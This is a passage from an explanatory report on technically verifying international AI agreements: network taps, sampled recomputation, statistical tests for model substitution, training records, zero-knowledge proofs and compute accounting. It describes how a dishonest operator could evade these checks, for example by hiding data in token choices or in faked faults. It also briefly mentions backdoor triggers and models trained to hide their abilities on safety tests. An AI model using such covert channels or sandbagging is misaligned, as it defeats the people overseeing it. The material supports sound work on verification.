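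Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building separate hardware for that purpose. An extra processor would monitor each AI chip and check its work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that protected it from tampering. The design would be open to inspection, so that rival states would not have to trust the same vendor. For checking past work, they think the enclosure would only need to show signs of tampering, provided that nobody could tamper with many chips unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also favours this standard over trying to make chips impossible to tamper with.

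The obstacle is how long the hardware would take to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with the processor built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to detach.

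## Capturing network traffic and recomputing samples

Chips with built-in monitors would take years to deploy. It would be quicker to leave the prover's chips unchanged and record the traffic on their network cables. Undeclared computation is of little use to anyone outside the building until its results leave. If a verifier has a record of everything that crossed the building's boundary, and can later check which computations produced it, the prover will find it hard to get hidden results out.

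*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, gives a detailed plan for doing this. It is a 2026 working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya invites readers to find its mistakes. The plan assumes two hostile states, each able to sabotage almost any chip. Cankaya wants equipment that a state could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

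### Hashes for the verifier, data for the prover

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without taking part in it. The simplest optical tap is a splitter made of two fibres with their glass cores fused, so that some of the light crosses from one into the other. The splitter contains no software or circuits, so both parties can inspect it under a microscope.

In Cankaya's design, a small device behind the splitter hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the traffic. Because the verifier can't tell from a hash what data it covers, the prover also writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes covers, such as a response to a particular request or a file download. The manifest is a self-report, but the prover has to write it without knowing which entries the verifier will check.

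*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, gives an example of how hashes are matched to responses. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and the model sends a response of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first response and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover has to look up both requests and supply the part of each response that the hash covers.

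Hashing packets in groups also protects the prover's data. A model's vocabulary has only around 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could easily guess the data behind a hash that covered a single token in a standard wrapper. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

The location of the taps determines what they can miss. Cankaya prefers the links between the AI servers and the outside world, which carry requests and responses as text. The links among the chips are much faster and mostly carry intermediate numbers. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between racks would miss traffic that stays within a rack. Taps on the outside links miss all the internal traffic, so they can't prevent Larkfield from training an undeclared model, contrary to claim C, but they make it harder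 to move the finished model out of the building unnoticed.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The prover may worry that the device that hashes the traffic will leak secrets to the verifier, and the verifier may worry that the prover will hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, specifies a Secure Gateway Device to address both problems.

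The sender of a packet can choose some of the values in its header, such as port numbers. A data centre could leak a secret through those choices or through the delays between packets. To prevent this, the device overwrites the free values with random ones and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If either party controlled the random values, it could use them to send its own messages, so each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

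A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the prover a copy of every hash the verifier receives, so the prover can check them against hashes it computes from its own copy of the traffic. The design does not require both parties to trust any single processor.

The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. Storage would cost more. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the team estimates up to 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes each token is sent in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. But it covers only one copy of the traffic, on 45,000 drives. Some drives would fail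 every year, and a prover that can't produce a record fails the challenge, so the prover would need backups.

The device is still a design, and the paper acknowledges that it needs empirical validation. There is more evidence for its separate parts. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading traffic, and researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The team's own software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second. Amodo Design, a company working on verification hardware, has compared different kinds of tap and, according to Cankaya, is still investigating whether passive splitters will work at the fastest link speeds. The design also assumes that the prover has no other way to communicate with its machines. Ensuring this would take guards, inspections, and defences against signals sent by radio or through the power lines.

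### One request from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield has installed this equipment and a customer asks its model to summarise a contract. In Cankaya's architecture, the request enters and the summary leaves through the same monitored link. Both pass through the tap in a stream that also contains other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' logins. The tap hashes this stream in groups of packets without identifying where the request begins or ends.

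The hashes leave through a gateway that Larkfield controls. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message that the verifier's tap might have hidden in the light itself. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could also carry a message. Instead, each party records when the hashes arrive. Larkfield checks the hashes, stores the traffic and adds the request to its manifest.

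Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, one of which covers the summary. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation facility in Larkfield's data centre. Larkfield then supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation, and no plaintext leaves the site.

The facility contains at least three separate sets of computers: one trusted by Larkfield, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each set reassembles the request and the summary from the packets, compares them with the hashes and the manifest, and reruns the model on the request. It then checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If none of the sets finds a problem,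 the facility releases little more than a confirmation of which hashes it checked.

Running a large model takes fast chips that neither party can fully inspect. Cankaya's solution is to have a small, simple computer send such a chip the request but not the summary that Larkfield claims the model produced. The simple computer then compares the chip's output with that summary. Even a sabotaged chip can't fake a match, because it never receives the summary.

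Three outcomes end the check early:

- **The data are missing or don't match the hash.** Larkfield has failed the challenge outright.
- **The recomputed output differs from the recorded one.** Larkfield may have supplied false details or run something else, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate.
- **The three sets of computers disagree.** The facility releases no result, and the parties investigate the disagreement.

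A dishonest verifier could use the last outcome to extract secrets. Its computers will have had access to Larkfield's weights and customers' messages, and the verifier could make them disagree on purpose to send out one bit of information each time. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on such faults. Arms control offers a precedent, as experimental systems have analysed radiation readings from a warhead and shown inspectors only a pass or a fail. If zero-knowledge proofs become efficient enough, they could replace the facility.

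### How many records to check

Suppose that a fraction p of Larkfield's records are false, and that checking a false record always exposes it. A randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − p. The chance that k randomly chosen records are all clean is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If Larkfield misreports one record in 1,000 and the verifier checks 3,200:

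1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

If Larkfield misreports one record in a million, 3,200 checks have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of catching it. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier needs:

k = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999999 ≈ 3 million

The rule of three for behavioural tests comes from the same calculation, but here the verifier samples real customer requests, so a clean result is evidence about actual use.

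The total number of records hardly affects how many must be checked, as long as it is much larger than the sample, so large operators need only a small share of their records recomputed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the work for 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. About three server processors could do the arithmetic in a day. Imitating an AI chip's rounding in software would multiply this work by at least ten. With that included, checking three million exchanges would take over 900 times as much work, or about 28,000 processors for a day, though far fewer AI chips could do it.

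Sampling therefore works well for catching violations that recur. If Larkfield served a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its responses, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But sampling is likely to miss a single serious violation, such as one response that helps someone make a weapon. If that response is one of 10 million records, 3,200 random checks have about one chance in 3,000 of including it. A prover that weighed the odds would be deterred only if its loss from getting caught were more than about 3,000 times its gain from the violation.

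Storing the evidence also helps with rare violations, because the verifier can return to it. If a victim or whistleblower comes forward, the verifier can demand the traffic from the hour of the alleged violation, even years later if the prover still has to keep it. The verifier can also search old samples again with better software. Cankaya expects AI systems to do much of the reading, so their mistakes would limit what such searches find.

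The formula also holds only if a check always exposes a false record. Suppose that Larkfield's safety filter was off for an hour, contrary to claim B. Recomputing a response would reveal this only if the filter should have blocked the request, because the response to a harmless request would be the same with or without the filter. If a check exposes a false record with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − dp)ᵏ. If d is one in 100, the verifier needs about 100 times as many checks.

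### Why honest results differ

AI chips often get a different answer when they repeat a calculation. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

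An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in groups. The grouping depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is processing together. Different groupings give slightly different totals, and if two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the texts can diverge completely. In one experiment, researchers ran the same request 1,000 times through a large open model, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different responses.

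A dishonest prover can blame rounding when a recomputed response doesn't match, as Larkfield could if it served a quantized model. A verifier has to either learn what rounding differences an honest prover would produce or reproduce the rounding exactly.

### Telling noise from substitution

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a statistical test based on how models choose words. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. These random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. A verifier that has the weights, the request and the seed can recompute the totals and check whether the provider's token had the highest one. In the experiments, honest providers and verifiers agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens.

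When the provider's token differs from the verifier's, the test measures how far the provider's total fell below that of the verifier's token. Suppose the verifier calculates a total of 12.31 for "large" and 12.30 for "big", the token the provider sent. Rounding could easily have reversed their order. If the total for "big" were only 9.1, rounding would be a poor explanation. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on several kinds of chip and software. It can process the whole text at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

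Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, using deliberate faults. The table gives results for the model on which the faults were hardest to detect. The scores cover only alarm thresholds that wrongly flag less than 1 per cent of batches without faults. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
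| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored context quantized to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Slightly more randomness in word choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This is much better than the output tests that Cai and colleagues tried. The complete failure in the last row is less serious than it looks, because a simpler measure, based on how probable the chosen tokens were, detected the extra randomness. The main test also detected it within a few thousand tokens when the provider and the verifier used the same chips and software.

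A second version of the test needs far fewer tokens but requires the provider to store a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. But this version shows only that the right model processed the text, so a provider could pass by producing a response some other way and then running the correct model over it. This would save no computing, so the test still removes the main commercial motive for cheating.

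In November 2025 the researchers tried the first version on five companies that served the same small Llama model. They turned off the random choice of words so that they didn't need a seed. Groq's results were consistent with the nearly full-precision model it advertised, and SiliconFlow's with its advertised 8-bit version. The other three companies' results differed more from the reference. Two of the three used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference and might be harmless. A company could also cheat by serving the model as advertised only when the random choice was off.

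Larkfield's customers couldn't run these tests because they don't have its weights, but a sealed facility could. Two papers also describe checks that allow for some numerical noise. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that measures how closely the responses to randomly chosen requests fit the claimed model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer recomputes parts of a job inside a trusted execution environment, with hashes to detect altered records and a numerical tolerance for the results.

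One problem with tolerating noise is false alarms. Suppose that Larkfield misreports one response in 1,000, and the verifier tests 3,200 responses separately with a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. The verifier can expect about three real violations and 32 false alarms. Pooling the responses would reduce the false alarms, but the verifier would then learn only that something was wrong with the batch.

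If the verifier accepts more than one possible token, the prover can also hide a message in its choices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that the prover can still hide about 0.1 bits per token when the verifier knows the seed. Across 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the prover manipulates every response, but leakage at that rate would defeat the purpose of the taps.

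### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya's 2026 paper on exact recomputation argues that most of this noise is avoidable. In tests on rented NVIDIA chips with ordinary software, repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit, provided that certain conditions stayed the same. To reproduce a result, a verifier needs to know:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, as quantized for use
- how the operator divided the model among chips
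- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The only true randomness in the tests came from a few routines for unpacking quantized weights. In those routines, different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. An operator can avoid using them.

The verifier may not need the same kind of chip. Cankaya built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an NVIDIA chip. For one of the two kinds of block that make up a small language model, the program matched every intermediate value on four types of chip. For the other, more complicated kind, it matched all 71 million values for a sequence of 4,000 tokens. This is strong evidence that the rounding is predictable. A verifier can therefore also use rounding to detect a false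 claim about the hardware, because a different chip would have rounded differently.

The program has not yet reproduced a model of the kind most leading companies use, which activates only some of its parts for each token. Cankaya expects the method to extend to those models because they involve no new kinds of arithmetic. The program also covers only NVIDIA chips and only inference. Training adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference does, although developers can choose routines that avoid this.

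Others have tried to make the results independent of the batch. An early version by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reduced the number of tokens a system could process by about 20 per cent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported very little slowdown with its V4 models. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in a consistent way before the user sees them, and rolls back any that differ. According to Cankaya, a 2025 system called Verde gets identical results from several NVIDIA chips by fixing the order of operations and using more precise numbers. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper about a commercial system, explains that if honest results are always identical, two parties can settle a dispute by checking whether theirs are equal.

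If software makes the output independent of batch size, a verifier can't tell by recomputing the output whether Larkfield added undeclared requests to the batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require software whose rounding depends on details such as batch size.

### Fault or violation

Even with exact recomputation, a verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Larkfield may have run a different model, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, an engineer may have recorded the wrong software version, or the evaluation software may have a bug. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A prover that can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as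 a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

If the facility made a random error, repeating the recomputation should remove the mismatch. If an engineer recorded the wrong software version, using the correct one should reproduce the output exactly, and the same correction should work for other records from that day. A one-off error in Larkfield's original computation is harder to identify, because the mismatch will persist every time the facility repeats the work. One such record among thousands would prove very little, but fifty from the same servers would be hard to explain by chance. They might still share an innocent fault.

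A careful prover could exploit this by keeping its violations about as frequent as ordinary faults. It could also invent faults. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates from published failure rates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. By choosing exactly when a response breaks off, a prover could hide up to 13 bits in each failure, or about a kilobit a day, which is enough for a short message but far too little to smuggle out a model.

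Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the steps in the draft and asks readers for lessons from verifying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements. The parties would need to agree on the steps before the first alarm, because afterwards the accused party would have a strong reason to resist disclosing more.

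## Training records and zero-knowledge proofs

Network taps on a data centre's outside links reveal little about a training run. Suppose Larkfield says it trained its March model for 100,000 more steps on a licensed collection of legal texts to produce its June model. To check this, a verifier needs a record of the run detailed enough to repeat any part of it.

### Rerunning part of a training run

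At each training step, the software takes the current weights and a batch of data, works out how to change the weights so that the model does better on that batch, and applies the change:

Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, Bₜ, s)

Here Wₜ is the set of weights at step t, Bₜ is the batch, s is the settings, including any random seeds, and U is the training code. Anyone who has all of these can calculate the next weights, except for the small rounding differences that complicate any recomputation on AI chips.

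Larkfield would hash its data and code before starting, record the seeds that determine the order of the data, and save a checkpoint every 100 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and of the running averages that the training code keeps. By the end, Larkfield has committed to 1,000 checkpoints. The verifier picks some of the 100-step segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rerunning 30 segments takes about 3 per cent of the computation used in the original run. It gives the verifier a 96 per cent chance of catching Larkfield if one segment in ten was falsified, but only a 3 per cent chance if a single segment was.

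The verifier must also check which weights the run started from. The hash of Larkfield's first checkpoint should match the hash of the March model. If a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch, the verifier can regenerate the random starting weights from an agreed seed. Without these checks, the developer could start from a model already trained in an undeclared run.

Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over stolen models. The owner could produce the checkpoints, which a thief supposedly could not do without as much work as the original training. Other researchers later showed that such records could be forged. Shavit's 2023 plan for inspecting chips relied on the same kind of record, which Shavit called a training transcript.

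In the same year, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, explored ways to check the data. A model does temporarily better on examples it has just seen. If Larkfield declares that it used a certain batch just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on those texts, and the verifier can test this without repeating the training. The checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. A few undeclared examples are harder to detect, because their effect on the weights may be no larger than the rounding differences.

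Rerunning segments also requires a place to run them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, but they call this "a tall order". Recent work has mostly tried to avoid needing such a data centre, by having a neutral party watch the training or by replacing the rerun with a mathematical proof.

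### Training on a neutral platform

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs the training and writes the record itself. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the settings. The platform trains the model in a fixed software environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials, a list of what went into the finished model. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a dataset or a set of weights matches the list. In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to any of these files, and producing the record added very little to the training time.

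The record is independent of the engineer only because the engineer cannot run code on the platform. Anyone who could run code there could falsify the record before the platform signed it. AIBoMGen therefore accepts only pre-approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. Larkfield could not use the platform because it writes its own training code. It also might not want to upload its weights and data to an outside service.

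The verifier also has to trust whoever operates the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, though they describe the current version as a proof of concept. They also review systems that rely on hardware instead of an operator. Atlas logs training inside a trusted execution environment on Intel processors. AICert uses a security chip's boot measurements to link the hashes of the data and settings to the finished weights, but it supports only fine-tuning inside its predefined software container. Both use attestation, so they depend on hardware keys and physical security.

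A bill of materials also records only what happens from the upload onward. If the engineer uploads an already-trained model, the platform can record its hash but has no evidence of how it was made.

### How a proof replaces the rerun

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a computation without the weights, a copy of the hardware or a trusted operator. Larkfield publishes a commitment to its weights, and later sends a customer a response with a proof that those weights produce that response from the customer's request. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

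The prover first has to express the model as arithmetic. Suppose that one small part of a network multiplies the inputs 3 and 5 by the weights 2 and 4, and adds the results. This becomes three equations, called constraints:

a = 2 × 3

b = 4 × 5

y = a + b

The prover has to show that it knows weights that match the commitment, and intermediate values a and b, that together satisfy all three. Some operations, such as exponentials, are hard to build from additions and multiplications. For these, the prover and verifier agree in advance on a table of correct input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

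A real model involves too many values to check one at a time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion for a 32-billion-parameter model processing 16,384 tokens. Most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check each of them in a few short rounds.

Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It splits them into two halves, which add up to 8 and 9, and sends the verifier the line that passes through those totals:

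g(t) = 8 + t

The line gives 8 at t = 0 and 9 at t = 1, and the verifier checks that these add up to 17. It then picks a random value of t, say 4, where the line gives 12. The prover must now merge the two halves using that value, replacing each pair a and b with a + 4(b − a). The pair 3 and 2 becomes −1, and the pair 5 and 7 becomes 13. These add up to 12, which matches the line's value at t = 4. Another round reduces these two numbers to one, which the prover shows is consistent with its original commitment.

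If the prover claimed a total of 18, it would have to send a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier picked the crossing point, the prover would have to defend another false total in the next round. Eventually it would reach a number that did not match the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Matrix multiplication, which is most of a language model's computation, consists of sums of products. For these sums the prover sends curves instead of lines, but the argument is the same. In practice, the software derives the verifier's choices from a hash of everything the prover has already sent, so the prover cannot pick convenient values and anyone can check the finished proof later.

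Real proofs do arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which is about 2.1 billion in Solberg's system. A total that reaches the prime starts again from zero, as a clock does at twelve, so a false equation can appear to hold. Solberg's system therefore also has to prove that every quantity stays below the prime.

A further layer of random masking makes a proof zero-knowledge. Without it, each proof discloses a few values that depend on the weights, and someone who collected enough proofs could work out the weights. Solberg has not yet added the masking and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough. For now, the system suits models whose weights are already public.

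### Why proving is slow

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but making one is much slower than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives several reasons. AI chips are fast because they multiply short, imprecise numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on longer ones. A chip running a model normally discards its intermediate values, but a prover must account for them all. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the job fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time. The prover must also commit to all this data and later answer questions about it.

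In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues still considered proofs impractical for language models, citing an estimate that the zkLLM system would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate assumed a separate 803-second proof for each token. Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once and also greatly reduce the underlying work. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of that gain comes from a faster chip and from leaving out the masking.

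Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software on 2 November 2026. It proves that responses came from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second when it handles requests in batches.

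The table compares these systems with ordinary execution. It also includes VeriLoRA, which proves training steps. Each used a single GPU.

| System | What it proved | Proving time | Multiple of ordinary computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, Llama 4 Maverick | 223 seconds | 72 to 94 |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | 50 |
| Sable | 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 398 seconds | 41 |
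| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | about 1,000 |

Sable's multiples look better than FlashProve's partly because Solberg compared Sable with Solberg's own software for running the model. The 4,096-token proof took about 90 times as long as the same computation on faster standard software, which is close to FlashProve's figure.

Published speeds can also depend heavily on the length of the job. DeepProve, another system, has a reported peak of 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), DeepProve took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest version of GPT-2, or about 9 tokens a minute. The hardware and settings differed, but fixed overhead probably explains much of the gap, since proofs for 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proofs for 4.

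At these prices Larkfield could not sensibly prove every response, but it could prove a sample. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents of rented GPU time. Proving a random sample of 3,200 responses would therefore cost about $205 and would very probably expose a provider that misreported one in 1,000. Larkfield would have to commit to all its responses before the verifier chose the sample.

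### What an inference proof covers

If the commitment matches the laboratory's copy, a valid inference proof is very strong evidence for claim A, that Larkfield serves the model the laboratory tested. But the proof applies to exact whole-number arithmetic, and companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently on different chips. A developer therefore has to convert its model to whole numbers and serve the converted version.

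The conversion changes the model. In Solberg's tests, the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions in ordinary text. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell modestly, from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent. Larkfield's laboratory would still need to test the converted model, because results from the original might not apply to it.

Adding proofs to a service that is already running would also be hard. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a comparison of 192 stored responses from ordinary floating-point software with FlashProve's whole-number version of the same model. Every response had at least one token that differed from the converted model's first choice, so a strict checker would have rejected them all, although nobody had substituted anything. FlashProve offers a looser standard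 that accepts some deviation, but this also gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the response. According to Solberg, the proof also does not check any deliberate randomness in the choice of words, and a response that the provider cut short passes as a valid shorter one. Sable covers the whole response, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Its proofs are 135 megabytes or more for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with about 19 megabytes for FlashProve.

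The program that checks the proof can have bugs. FlashProve comes with a slow checker that the developers verified using Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a fast one for everyday use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the two checkers agreed on every test proof, but that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in Claude.

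*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to remove these restrictions by proposing proofs for responses from unmodified serving software, including random sampling. Its main result so far is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. The argument that the proofs reveal nothing is still incomplete.

A much faster method gives up some certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, and the customer checks a few randomly chosen chains of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of the same 7-billion-parameter model. But a small deviation could fall outside the chosen chains, and each check reveals some of the model's weights. Larkfield might accept that disclosure to an auditor bound by a confidentiality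 agreement, but probably not to every customer.

### Proofs about training

A training step includes everything in an inference step and then works backwards through the model to update the weights, so proving it takes more computation. The largest published results are for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Even with fewer weights to update, VeriLoRA's proofs took about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. At that rate, proving a three-month training run would take 250 years on the same hardware. Full training updates all the weights, so its proofs would probably take even longer.

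Proving small fine-tuning jobs is feasible. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that ties proofs to declared data sources and took about 17 seconds to prove each step in its less demanding setting. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take roughly two days, but a laptop could check the combined proof in 132 milliseconds. If Larkfield's June model were a LoRA version of its March model, Larkfield could prove that its declared steps, on its committed texts, turned the March model into the June one.

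Some proofs cover only one feature of training. In differentially private training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise, which makes it harder to extract personal data from the model. With a system called VeriDP, the developer can prove that it did both at every step. The system works on models of up to 11 million parameters, far smaller than current large language models, and takes 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core.

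*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. An auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves that its committed weights reach a claimed score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, this took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. The proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. Although the paper calls this a proof of training, it establishes only how well the finished weights perform. Larkfield could pass with weights that it had copied from a competitor or trained on data it never declared. A variant that compares two checkpoints could show that the model improved on the declared texts, but not what else was used to make it.

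Hardware might provide similar assurances with far less overhead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring processors for AI chips that could combine their records across many chips into one signed statement, for example that a model's training stayed below a certain number of operations. For large training runs, such a statement is more realistic over the next few years than a cryptographic proof of every step.

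### Lawful data and safe models

Commitments and proofs identify the training data but don't show whether the developer had a right to use it. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention LAION-5B, a public image collection in which Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material. A developer could hash every file in that collection and produce a valid proof that it had trained a model on them. For Larkfield's legal texts, a verifier would also need to see the licences and check that they cover the committed files.

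A proof of training does not show that a model is safe, because training can be executed correctly and still produce a dangerous model. Someone could place examples in the committed data that train the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. An inspector who read the data might find them, but a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide the data. The more a developer relies on that secrecy, the more the verifier has to decide in advance what the proof must cover.

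A developer could also prove that its committed model reached a certain score on a safety test. Petrie and colleagues point out that the developer might have trained the model to hide its abilities on such tests. Hardware records could perhaps show that no such training took place, but the researchers expect this to be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets. Even a complete proof for the June model would cover only the chips that trained it, so Larkfield could have been training something else on other chips.

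## Checking power, location and total computing use

A record of computing covers only the machines that produced it, but claim C, that no undeclared training took place, is about all of Larkfield's chips. A hidden run could have used chips the verifier knows about, during hours when Larkfield says they were idle or doing something else. It could also have used chips the verifier doesn't know about, or chips that are no longer where Larkfield says they are.

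### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting compares the computing that a set of chips could have done with the computing that their operator has declared. Suppose Larkfield declares 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In practice they will do far less, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, for each other or for work. Their utilisation is the share of the maximum that they achieve. If it averages 40 per cent:

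10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Larkfield declares one training run in this period, for a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the model on the token, and the other four or so work out how to change the weights. The declared run therefore needed:

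6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That leaves 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 42 per cent of the total, for Larkfield to explain. The run would have kept the whole cluster busy for about 52 days, leaving about 38 days of computing unaccounted for.

An honest developer could explain the gap in many ways. Answering customers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so processing 10 trillion tokens for customers would take Larkfield's model 4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third of the gap. Failed runs, small experiments and safety tests might account for the rest. But each explanation is another declaration, which the verifier would have to check by sampling and recomputing.

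The size of the gap also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation:

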